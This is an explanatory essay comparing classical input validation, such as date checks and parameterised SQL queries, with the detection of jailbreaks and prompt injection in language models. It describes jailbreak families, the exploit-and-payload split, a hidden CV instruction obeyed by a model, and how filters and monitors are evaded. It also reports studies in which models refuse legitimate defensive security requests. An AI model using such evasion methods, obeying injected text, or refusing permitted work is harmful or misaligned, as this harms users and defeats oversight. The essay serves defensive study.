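# Input validation, natural language and the detection of jailbreaks

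## Language models, jailbreaks and what a detector has to decide

Jailbreak detection means deciding whether text sent to an AI language model is an attempt to get around the model's safety rules. Input validation is an older, related task in which a program checks incoming data against a precise description of what it can accept. A booking form that asks for a date can reject anything that isn't a date. A chatbot accepts any text, so its developers have no such description. They have to judge the sender's intent instead, and they can flag a harmless request or miss a jailbreak.

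### From prompt to response

A language model is a program that continues text. Its input, the prompt, contains the user's message and whatever the developer adds, such as standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, a web page or a file. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these numbers through many layers of calculation, then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text for each new token until the response is complete. Reasoning models work the same way, but write out intermediate steps before the answer.

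A language model's skill comes from training. During pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model that will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the typical sequence that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. People also compare responses, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

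Safety training uses the same tools. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a prompt containing such a request. They also have to stop it from declining too much, since a model that refuses every chemistry question is useless to a chemistry student. In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports progress on both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals.

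Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests, not a list of forbidden ones to check against. The model generates a refusal token by token like any other response, because training has made it probable, and a differently worded prompt can make another response more probable. NIST describes two ways this happens. Safety training covers a narrower range of text than pre-training, so the model can interpret some prompts that its safety examples don't cover. The model has also learned to follow instructions, and an attacker can write instructions that conflict with its tendency to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain from training alone, but it leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

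### Exploit and payload

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give help its safety rules forbid. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines this formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse, and applies a transformation $T$ to produce a jailbreak prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model returns a response, $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, given $R$ and $P_{harm}$, finds that the response fulfils the original request. The judge does not look at $P_j$, because the transformation may have changed the wording too much for a meaningful comparison.

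A deployed detector has less information than that judge. It never receives $P_{harm}$, so it must infer from the transformed prompt, and perhaps the response, whether the prompt derives from a forbidden request.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, split a malicious prompt into two consecutive parts: the exploit, which defeats the safety rules, and the payload, which is the forbidden request. Much of their data comes from a website where people in 2023 posted exploits with a blank space for the payload and voted on which ones worked. A well-trained model will mostly refuse a payload unaided if there is no exploit. An elaborate fictional frame with no payload may be a novelist's work. The two parts are not always easy to separate. If an attacker writes the request in code, the coding is the exploit and the payload is inside it.

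Developers worry more about reusable exploits than about those that work with only one payload. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for most forbidden requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains the concern using the example of a non-expert who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon. This person needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A trick that works once, or that yields vague or garbled answers, is of little use to them, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model without safeguards. Sharma's team at the AI company Anthropic therefore set ten forbidden questions when it paid outsiders to attack its system, and tied the payment to how many of them a participant could get answered.

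Reusability also has a drawback for the attacker, since an exploit that circulates with hundreds of different payloads gives a detector hundreds of examples to learn from. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild so far are universal, reasoning that a single-use one takes effort and can't be shared. Their evidence comes from 2023 and from sites for sharing reusable exploits, so it is a poor guide to what a careful attacker with one goal would do.

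The techniques are many. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts them into seven families, but four broad kinds account for much of the research:

- In role-play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character, or inside a story, to which the safety rules supposedly don't apply.
- Disguise means rewriting the request in a cipher, an uncommon language or altered spelling that the model can still interpret.
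- Gradual steering spreads the attack over many turns, starting with harmless questions and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps.
- Machine-optimised text comes from a search program that tries out strings of characters and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply.

A detector that does well on one kind of jailbreak may not do well on another. Optimised text often looks like gibberish, which helps a detector spot it, but a gradual attack may contain no single message that would seem odd.

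### Who is attacking whom

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, an attack in which a model obeys text from an untrusted third party as if it were an instruction. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now use it for any attempt to trick a model. He regards jailbreaking as a different issue. Usage still varies, and NIST calls some attacks by the user "direct prompt injection" and the third-party kind "indirect".

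In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is entitled to give the model instructions and uses that position to ask for forbidden help. The people at risk are mostly outside the conversation. In prompt injection, the user is often the victim. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model obeys, though the recruiter asked for nothing improper. The two attacks can also combine, when a third party plants a jailbreak in a document that the model will later read.

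This difference matters for a detector because an injected instruction need not be harmful in itself. A request to forward an email is ordinary if it comes from the mailbox's owner, but it is theft if it comes from a stranger's message. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of AI agents, which are models that run in a loop and operate tools such as email. They scored the monitors on a scale where 1.0 means perfect separation of attacks from harmless transcripts and 0.5 is no better than chance. On prompt injection, monitors that looked for harmful content scored 0.52, while monitors that assessed what the agent was doing scored 0.99. The 0.99 is probably inflated because all the injections followed one template, but the failure of the content-based monitors is hard to dismiss.

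A defender against prompt injection can at least check where a piece of text came from, even though the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens with no built-in boundary between them. Checking the source doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the text comes from the user, as it should, and the defender can judge it only by its meaning.

### Where a detector can stand

A detector is any mechanism that decides whether a prompt, a response or a conversation is a jailbreak. Most are classifiers, trained models that sort inputs into harmless and harmful. Developers can place a detector at several points around the language model, and its position determines what information it can use.

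A detector in front of the model reads only the prompt. It can stop an attack before the model produces any output, but it has to predict whether the response would be harmful. Many of the jailbreak attempts it catches would have failed anyway. It is also the detector most vulnerable to disguised requests, because a request split into scattered pieces may not be recognizable until the model puts them together.

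A detector on the output has to recognise forbidden help, but not the exploit that produced it. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates at every token, from the text so far, whether the complete response will be harmful. The system cuts the response off when the classifier's score passes a threshold, though the user may already have read the beginning. Such a detector can also miss a response that makes sense only to someone who has seen the prompt, such as one in a private code that the user set up earlier. Timing matters more when the model is an agent, because its output includes actions. In the injection transcripts of Pramod and colleagues, the typical gap between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the execution of the attacker's goal was two messages.

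An exchange classifier reads a response together with the prompt that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared one with an older pair of separate input and output classifiers by having people attack both (red-teaming). The attackers found 13 serious failures of the pair in 695,000 queries and 2 of the exchange classifier in 226,000. The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half that of the pair, but it cost about 50% more to run. Two failures are too few for a precise ratio, and the systems guarded different models, but a lower rate is what one would expect from a detector that reads both the prompt and the response.

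An activation probe works from a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce as it processes each token, rather than from the text itself. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that probes reuse numbers the model has already computed, whereas running a second language model over the same text takes much more compute. Operators can therefore run a probe on everything and send only suspicious exchanges to a slower classifier, an arrangement that *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes as a cascade. *Undercurrent* (2026) argues that a probe can also, in principle, raise a flag before any problematic token appears, because the signals exist while the model is still processing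 its input. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents the model over the internet cannot use one.

Each of these detectors looks at a single conversation. A detector that works across a user's history, or across many users, can detect a task that someone has divided into innocent-looking parts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that a standard monitor caught attacks spread over many accounts only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. They instead group similar requests from different accounts and have a language model read each suspicious group as a whole. The operator must therefore keep and compare what different customers write, which a filter on single prompts does not require.

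Large developers place defenses at several points. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, activation classifiers, and offline detection after the fact. It also says it sets stricter limits on what the model will do for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

### Two ways to be wrong

Wherever it stands, a detector makes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector reads 10,000 harmless prompts and 200 jailbreaks:

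| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Jailbreaks | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The detector's false positive rate is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Its false negative rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Each rate uses only its own row, so neither changes if jailbreaks become rarer, but a larger proportion of flags will be false alarms.

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users. Because either rate is close to meaningless without the other, researchers usually fix the false positive rate and report the share of attacks the detector misses at that setting. At a false positive rate of 1%, Piet and colleagues found that PromptGuard, an existing jailbreak classifier, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their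 collection. In a live service, even 1% can be more than a developer will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. This is a flag rate rather than a false positive rate, because nobody had labelled the traffic in advance and some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks.

Labelling the prompts is also difficult, because a failed jailbreak attempt could reasonably count as either harmless or malicious. Piet and colleagues let their prompt detector classify failed attempts either way and require only that it block successful jailbreaks.

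## How structured input is validated, and what makes it work

Input validation works best on fields where people agree about which values are valid, such as dates. The date 31 April doesn't exist, so a booking form can reject it without considering who typed it or why, and two programmers who write the check separately will reject the same dates.

### A field with an exact answer

Suppose the form asks for a date in the form 2026-04-30. The program receives a string of characters and can check it in steps:

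1. It counts the characters and rejects the string unless there are ten.
2. It checks the format, which is four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits.
3. It converts the three groups of digits to whole numbers.
4. It checks the ranges. The month must lie between 1 and 12, and the day between 1 and the length of that month. February has 29 days if the year divides by 4, except that a century year must divide by 400.

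There are 73,049 valid dates from 1900 through 2099. A programmer could store them all in a table, but the rule for checking them is shorter.

*C5* (2018), by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes much of the guidance web developers follow, separates syntactic validity (the data has the expected form) from semantic validity (the value is acceptable for the task). A real date can still be semantically invalid. For example, a booking has to start before it ends. *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024), a set of lecture notes from Radboud University, adds that a future date makes no sense as a date of birth, and a past date makes no sense for a hotel booking. A program can check these rules exactly if it has today's date.

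The check has to run on the website's server, because anyone can bypass a check that runs on their own machine, as GitHub (2022) warns, and send the server whatever they like. Many sites also check the date in the browser, or show a calendar that offers only real dates, mainly as a convenience.

Programmers sometimes get date checks wrong. In *Doing Right by Neighbor O'Hara*, a mock sermon on input handling, Bogk imagines a woman born on 1 January 1970. Many systems count time from that day and store it as zero, which a careless check can mistake for a missing value. Anyone can confirm from a calendar that the date is valid, so the bug is in the check.

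### Allowlists and denylists

The date check is an allowlist, a rule that accepts only what it describes. OWASP gives another for usernames, `^[a-z0-9_]{3,16}$`, which accepts 3 to 16 characters, each a lowercase letter, a digit or an underscore. About $10^{25}$ usernames fit this pattern, too many to list, but a program can check any string by reading at most 17 characters.

A denylist rejects what it describes and accepts everything else. MDN's *Input validation*, a documentation page for web developers, shows the same JavaScript check written as an allowlist and as a denylist. The allowlist accepts an input that is at least 0 and at most 10, while the denylist rejects an input below 0 or above 10. They agree on ordinary numbers, but in JavaScript comparing the word "ten" with a number gives "false" in either direction, so the allowlist rejects the word and the denylist accepts it. MDN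 recommends allowlists because they reject values that the programmer never thought of.

Attackers look for harmful values that a denylist misses. OWASP describes a filter that blocks a script tag in capital letters but misses the same tag in lower case. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that denylists often cover only the best-known bad inputs. OWASP considers denylists useful for spotting obvious attacks, but not as a defence on their own.

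### One standard form before checking

A check can also fail because the same value can be written in more than one way. In Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, a program can store é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a simple comparison treats them as different. SEI's *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them* requires Java programs to convert text to one standard form before checking it, a step called canonicalisation. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs*, a checklist for developers, includes this step and puts validation after decoding. Otherwise an attacker can encode a forbidden sequence so that the check misses it and a later part of the program restores it.

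This order creates a problem because the conversion has to run on unchecked input. Poll's example is a compressed file of 42 KB that expands to 4.3 GB and can overwhelm the machine that unpacks it for inspection. A program can make a rough check before converting, or limit the time and memory the conversion can use.

Repairing bad input is riskier than rejecting it. If a filter deletes a forbidden sequence, the characters on either side can join to form a new one, which caused a vulnerability recorded in 2005. Under the OWASP checklist, any input that fails validation is rejected.

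### Checking against a grammar

Length, range and pattern checks suit short fields. But a document or a database query has parts nested inside other parts, and checking it requires a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid input and nothing else. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) propose treating all input this way. The valid inputs form a language $L$, and a program called a parser validates an input $x$ by deciding whether $x \in L$.

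Some languages need a more powerful parser than others. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can check the username pattern but not brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to count the open brackets and their number has no limit. Formats in which one field gives the length of another, as in most network protocols, need a still more powerful parser. For the most expressive languages, no program can determine for every input whether it is valid. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to choose the simplest language that meets their needs, and a parser no more powerful than that language requires.

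A good parser accepts only strings in $L$ (soundness), accepts every string in $L$ (completeness), and always finishes. Relative to its own grammar, its false negative rate is zero because it is sound, and its false positive rate is zero because it is complete. Sassaman and colleagues propose that programmers write the grammar first and use a tool to generate the parser from it. Many programs instead rely on handwritten checks in several places. MITRE now suggests the grammar-based approach as a remedy for weak validation.

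Strict validation runs against Postel's principle, an early rule of internet design that told programmers to be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) partly blame misreadings of that rule for the spread of insecure software. *The Postel Principle Patch* offers a replacement: "Be definite about what you accept."

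### A surname with an apostrophe

Surnames are hard to validate strictly. "Any string of characters is likely to be a valid name", Bogk writes, and he would check little more than the character encoding. A website can limit the length, but it has to accept the apostrophe in names like O'Brien.

The apostrophe causes trouble when the program looks the customer up. Many databases take their commands in a language called SQL, which uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. Suppose the program builds its command by joining strings, with the surname in the middle. For a customer called Murphy the result is fine:

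`SELECT balance FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Murphy'`

For O'Brien it is not:

`SELECT balance FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database reads the surname as O, tries to interpret the rest as part of the command, and reports an error, so O'Brien can't see the balance. Someone who chooses the characters after the apostrophe carefully can change what the command does. This is called SQL injection, and David C notes that one innocent-looking field on a web page can let an attacker extract or modify the entire database.

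Banning the apostrophe would stop the attack, but it would also reject names like O'Brien. Willison (2012), in *What are the best practices to avoid XSS and SQL Injections attacks*, called input validation a red herring for this reason. He would check that a date field contains a date, but thought that validating names and comments would lead to banning people called O'Reilly. Poll points out that a ban would also exclude residents of the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch.

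Programmers have also tried keeping the apostrophe and "escaping" it, which means marking it, usually with a backslash, so that the database treats it as ordinary text. The programming language PHP once had a feature that escaped all input automatically. But a surname may also appear on a web page or in an email, where different characters are special, and a name escaped for the database shows up on an address label as O\\'Brien. PHP dropped the feature, which escaped text too early, in 2012. As Bogk argues, a programmer handling the input cannot know everywhere the text will end up.

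A parameterised query solves the problem. The program first gives the database a command with a placeholder where the surname will go:

`SELECT balance FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this command first, which fixes what it will do, and then inserts the surname as a value. It never parses the surname as SQL. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that if an attacker types a fragment of SQL into the field, the database looks for a customer with that name. This protection works without anyone having to determine whether a person who typed an apostrophe is an attacker.

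Sources differ on how far this has reduced SQL injection. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. The OWASP cheat sheet calls such flaws very common. The two agree on the remedy, but neither gives figures. They may have different software in mind, since a new site built with a modern framework gets parameterised queries with almost no extra work, unlike a twenty-year-old program.

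### Four conditions

The two fields are safe for different reasons. A program can decide exactly which dates are valid, whereas it can accept nearly any surname because the database never treats one as a command. Together they suggest four conditions for protecting a program from hostile input:

1. Someone can write down the set of acceptable inputs, and a program can compute whether an input belongs to it.
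2. Every input in that set is safe for the program that receives it.
3. The checker and the program interpret each input in the same way.
4. The system keeps data and commands apart by construction, so that data cannot become a command whatever it contains.

If $A$ is the acceptable set and $S$ is the set of inputs the program can handle safely, the second condition is $A \subseteq S$. A date field meets the first three conditions so well that it hardly needs the fourth. A surname field easily meets the first condition, but this helps little because $A$ contains almost everything. The second condition then fails if the program builds commands by joining strings. A parameterised query meets the fourth condition, and so makes the second hold again.

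A prompt in ordinary language meets none of the four in full, but ordinary software often breaks them too.

### When the acceptable set is too complicated or unsafe

The first condition depends on people agreeing about what is valid. Web addresses have two competing official specifications. Poll cites a 2021 study that found many disagreements among 16 software libraries for parsing web addresses and led to eight entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Other formats have a single specification, but it is so large that programmers struggle to implement it. In one week of October 2018, for example, Foxit fixed 124 security flaws in its PDF viewer and Adobe fixed 47 in its own. Free text, by contrast, is difficult because there is so little to specify. ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free-form Unicode text in Python* quotes OWASP guidance that fields such as blog entries are the hardest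 to validate.

Even a precise specification doesn't guarantee that valid input is safe. According to OWASP, a valid email address can still contain an SQL injection. The Blaster worm, which spread through Windows computers in 2003, exploited code that did validate its input. The vulnerable fragment, which Poll reproduces, checks that a web address is valid and short enough for the memory reserved for it, then copies characters until it reaches a slash. The check works correctly, but it doesn't test for a slash, so copying an address without one runs past the end of the reserved memory.

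### When the checker and the program disagree

Attackers can also exploit differences in how two programs read the same input, even when each program seems to work. Browsers confirm a website's identity with a certificate, a file that a trusted authority signs after checking who owns the name in it. Sassaman and colleagues describe certificates that the authority's software read as containing a name belonging to the attacker, while some browsers read the same bytes as paypal.com because they had different rules for where a name ends.

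Such disagreements, which engineers call parser differentials, can occur inside a single program. A security fix for Log4j, a widely used logging library, failed in 2021 because one parser classified an address as local and safe, and a second parser then extracted a different address from the same text. The difference can also be trivial. Gmail ignores dots in the first part of an email address, but Netflix did not. In 2018, this let scammers open Netflix accounts and have Netflix ask other people for their card details.

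Tools for validating SQL have had the same weakness. Sassaman and colleagues reviewed several that approximated the set of permitted queries with simple patterns, which can't keep track of nested brackets. The designers of one tool had argued that such nesting didn't arise in practice, but Sassaman's team searched the grammar of PostgreSQL, a popular database, and found four places where it did. They favour Dejector, a tool from 2005 that starts with a set of known good queries and cuts the database's own grammar down to the rules needed for queries of the same structure. Using PostgreSQL's grammar avoids the mismatch but ties Dejector to one version of PostgreSQL's parser.

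A web application firewall is separate from the application it protects. It inspects requests on their way to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, often by comparing them with a denylist. An older OWASP page, *Canonicalization, locale and Unicode*, notes that browsers, servers and firewalls all handle regional text settings differently. Text that the firewall lets through as harmless may therefore turn into something else inside the application. Evasion is well known, and the related reading in OWASP's cheat sheet includes an article on getting SQL injection past these firewalls.

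Network intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for signs of attack, have the same difficulty. A keynote at the Troopers (2015) security conference traced it to a 1998 paper by Ptacek and Newsham on evading them. To catch everything, a monitor has to process each message exactly as its target does, including the target's mistakes. Sassaman and colleagues argue that for complex formats, nobody can verify in general that two programs match in this way. They conclude that attaching a monitor to a vulnerable program may help against well-known exploits but is not a viable solution, because the original flaw remains. This is a fair objection to installing a monitor instead of repairing the program, but it seems too harsh if the monitor is a temporary measure until someone makes the repair.

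### When data and commands can't be fully separated

Parameterised queries also have gaps. A placeholder can stand for a value such as a surname, but not for the name of a table or the direction in which to sort the results. For these cases, OWASP recommends an allowlist, in which the program uses the input only to choose among options already written in its code. Programmers can also defeat the protection by joining the user's text into the command before sending it to the database. The database then parses that text as part of the command, so the injection still works.

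Web pages are harder to protect than databases. In cross-site scripting, an attacker submits text that another visitor's browser runs as a program. Poll finds no clean equivalent of the parameterised query for web pages, because a page mixes text, addresses and program code, and each needs its own form of escaping. Willison estimated in 2012 that tools that escape text automatically cover 95% of cases. Since some attacks will get through, OWASP also tells developers to limit what each database account may do. If an account can only read two columns, an attacker who succeeds in injecting a query through it can do no more than read those columns.

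## Why free-form language fails the conditions for validation

A chatbot's message box, like the surname field, has to accept nearly everything a person might type. A parameterised query protects the surname field anyway. People write to a chatbot to tell it what to do, so a chatbot can't use the same protection, and the developer has to decide which instructions the model should follow.

### Form and meaning

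A property of a text is syntactic if a program can determine it from the characters alone, such as whether the text contains a certain word. It is semantic if it depends on what the text means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a ban on slurs from a fixed list as an example of a syntactic rule, and a ban on instructions for illegal activities as an example of a semantic one. Rewording separates the two. If the meaning stays the same, so do the semantic properties, but the syntactic ones can change. (Web developers use "semantic" more narrowly, and a program can check the semantic validity of a booking date exactly.)

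Suppose that a superstitious theatre wants its chatbot to avoid discussing *Macbeth*, and its programmer blocks every message that contains the name:

| Message | Contains "Macbeth" | About the play |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in Macbeth? | Yes | Yes |
| What happens in the Scottish play? | No | Yes |
| How does the tragedy with the thane and the three witches end? | No | Yes |
| Ewan Macbeth here, I'd like a refund for Friday | Yes | No |

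The rule gets only the first message right. The programmer can add "the Scottish play" and "witches" to the list, but "witches" would also block questions about a children's Halloween show. David C warns against using the same approach against prompt injection, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a blocked sentence.

Glukhov and colleagues write $\Sigma^*$ for the set of all strings of tokens and $P \subset \Sigma^*$ for the permissible ones. A company can describe its $P$ in a sentence, such as "requests that don't seek help with a crime", but a program can't compute membership in $P$ from that sentence. The number of possible messages isn't the obstacle, since one short pattern described all the valid usernames.

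People can often judge the intent behind a prompt. For *OpenSafeIntent*, a set of test prompts, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 115 groups of prompts, each posing one task with benign, ambiguous and malicious intent. Four students who reviewed the intent labels accepted all the benign and malicious ones and 97.8% of the ambiguous ones. That is close to the agreement people reach about dates, although these prompts made the intent unusually plain. But there is no rule that would let a program reach the same verdicts.

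Developers therefore train classifiers on examples instead. A classifier that had learned the semantic property would give the same verdict on any two texts with the same meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this on six openly available guard models, which are classifiers that check another model's text. The guard models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and judged responses rather than prompts. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98. "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" is also a refusal, but it scored 0.41, which counted as unsafe, probably because it contains the word "unsafe".

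Pinneri and Louizos then generated paraphrases of many responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict. The share was below 1% for responses that a classifier had confidently rated safe. For those confidently rated unsafe, it ranged from 36% to 75%, depending on the classifier. Some of these rates are exact fractions, such as a half or three quarters, which suggests that they come from few responses. But a reversal from unsafe to safe lets harmful text through.

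Training can reduce the problem. Pinneri and Louizos trained each classifier to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. With the average of the existing scores as the target, the verdicts became more consistent, apparently because the classifiers drifted towards calling everything safe, but accuracy fell. A more cautious target cut the variation by about 58% and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average. The results were mixed in styles the training had not covered, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger version of LLaMA Guard, reversals fell from 58% to 37% among responses it had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% among those it had rated safe.

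Wording also affects much larger models' own decisions about whether to help. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five versions of each ambiguous prompt. On average, a model answered all five versions safely for 53% of prompts, all five unsafely for 21%, and some safely and others unsafely for 25%. Some of these mixed results would have occurred without rewording, because most of the models ran with their usual randomness. The grader, another language model, was also imperfect. On ambiguous prompts, its harm scores differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a single human.

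### The same question from different people

Even if a classifier interpreted every prompt perfectly, the safety of some questions would still depend on who is asking. For example, a nurse may ask for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller to treat a patient, a parent may ask to prevent an accident, and someone else may ask to plan self-harm. If they all type the same words, a detector that receives only those words must treat them alike.

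This breaks the condition that every acceptable input is safe. A date is valid whoever types it, so a programmer can define safety as a property of the input $x$. For the question about painkillers, safety is a property of the pair $(x, u)$, where $u$ is the user, including their intentions, so no list of acceptable texts can capture it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a user who claims to be a doctor and asks about maximum doses, and another who claims to be a penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems and report the weaknesses) and asks about a piece of malware. Claude usually can't verify these claims. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 users send the same message, and choosing the response that is best for the whole group. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous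 gas when combined, most are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can answer. It should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

Anthropic gives no formula, but the reasoning amounts to a comparison of expected benefit and harm. Let $q$ be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, $H$ the extra harm that each of them could do with it, and $B$ the benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm if

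$$(1-q)\,B > q\,H.$$

If $H$ is a million times $B$, about one misuser per million users is enough to reverse the decision. Nobody knows $q$, and it can change. Once attackers discover that a certain wording gets an answer, a larger share of the people who use it will be attackers.

Computer security is harder still, because defenders need to know what attackers know. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The request could come from a developer preparing to release a product or from an attacker who has stolen the code.

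*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured what this does to defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, if vague or evasive answers count as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. Prompts with those words probably also involved more sensitive tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

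The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that included a claim of permission, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of prompts without one. When the researchers removed the claims and kept the tasks, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the tasks don't explain the whole difference. Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure to take authorisation into account. But a claim of permission is easy to make, attackers make it too, and a model can't check it. If most people who volunteer one are lying, it is reasonable to treat it as a warning sign.

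The refusals depended on more than alarming words. Campbell and colleagues trained a classifier to predict them from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, and it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused prompts that were similar in topic to harmful ones. Topic is a semantic property, but defenders' prompts share it with attackers'. The argument has continued with newer models, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports in the case of Claude Fable 5.

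*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training a model to keep its answers within safe limits whatever the user intends, instead of judging whether the prompt is safe. For instance, the model can give general information where full detail would be dangerous. The nurse and the parent then get some help even if the model can't tell them from anyone else.

General answers can still be unsafe, though. When Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to ambiguous prompts by type, the grader rated 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. An overview can reveal how something works and where it is weak. The grader rated only 19% of answers unsafe when they turned the request into a safer task and dealt with that task concretely. But such an answer may be useless to a defender who needed help with the original request.

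### When a model can interpret more than its filter

The theatre's customers could also ask about *Macbeth* in Welsh, misspell the title, or allude to a forest that appears to walk. A large language model can interpret all of these, but a small filter trained mainly on English may interpret the same message differently and let it through.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that a misspelled word often keeps its harmful meaning while escaping a filter that looks for the correct spelling. More generally, a capable model can follow instructions for converting text from one form into another, so a user can send a request, or ask for the answer, in a form that the model can decode and the filter can't. Browsers and issuing authorities interpreted certificates differently because of a mistake that a programmer could correct. But the gap in ability between a model and its filter is deliberate, because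 the filter has to process every message and a small one is cheaper and faster. The gap widens if a company upgrades its model but keeps the old filter. Theorists have based impossibility proofs on this gap.

For structured input, programmers reduce such disagreements by converting everything to a standard form before checking it. This works for characters, but meaning has no standard form. A developer could have another model restate each message in plain English and check the restatement, but that model would have to be nearly as capable as the first to recognise all the languages, codes and allusions that the first can. This would eliminate the saving from using a small filter.

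The other remedy is to have the checker and the program use the same parser, as Dejector did when it borrowed the database's own grammar. The nearest equivalents are asking the model itself to judge the prompt and using an activation probe, which works from the numbers the model has already computed. An experiment by Uppaal and colleagues suggests how well the first might work. They showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked whether each prompt called for a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose a full answer, so as checkers they would have repeated their mistake. Others, including GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so they would have caught some of their own errors.

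A bigger filter is probably more consistent, but the evidence is limited. Pinneri and Louizos tested a smaller and a larger version of each of three guard models. Before the extra training, the larger version in every pair reversed its verdicts less often, by half a percentage point to six points. All six models were much smaller than the leading chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about a filter about as large as the model it protects.

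### "Next token"

A parameterised query keeps data out of the command, and hardware can enforce a similar boundary. David C mentions a feature of ARM processors that tags each region of memory with its purpose and prevents programs from using that region for anything else.

A language model contains no such boundary. David C argues in the National Cyber Security Centre's blog post of December 2025 that there are no data or instructions inside the model, only ever the "next token". The model continues the text, whether it comes from the recruiter's request or the hidden line in the applicant's CV. Developers can train the model to prioritise some parts of the sequence, mark the parts that are data, or try to detect injected instructions. David C sees all these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks.

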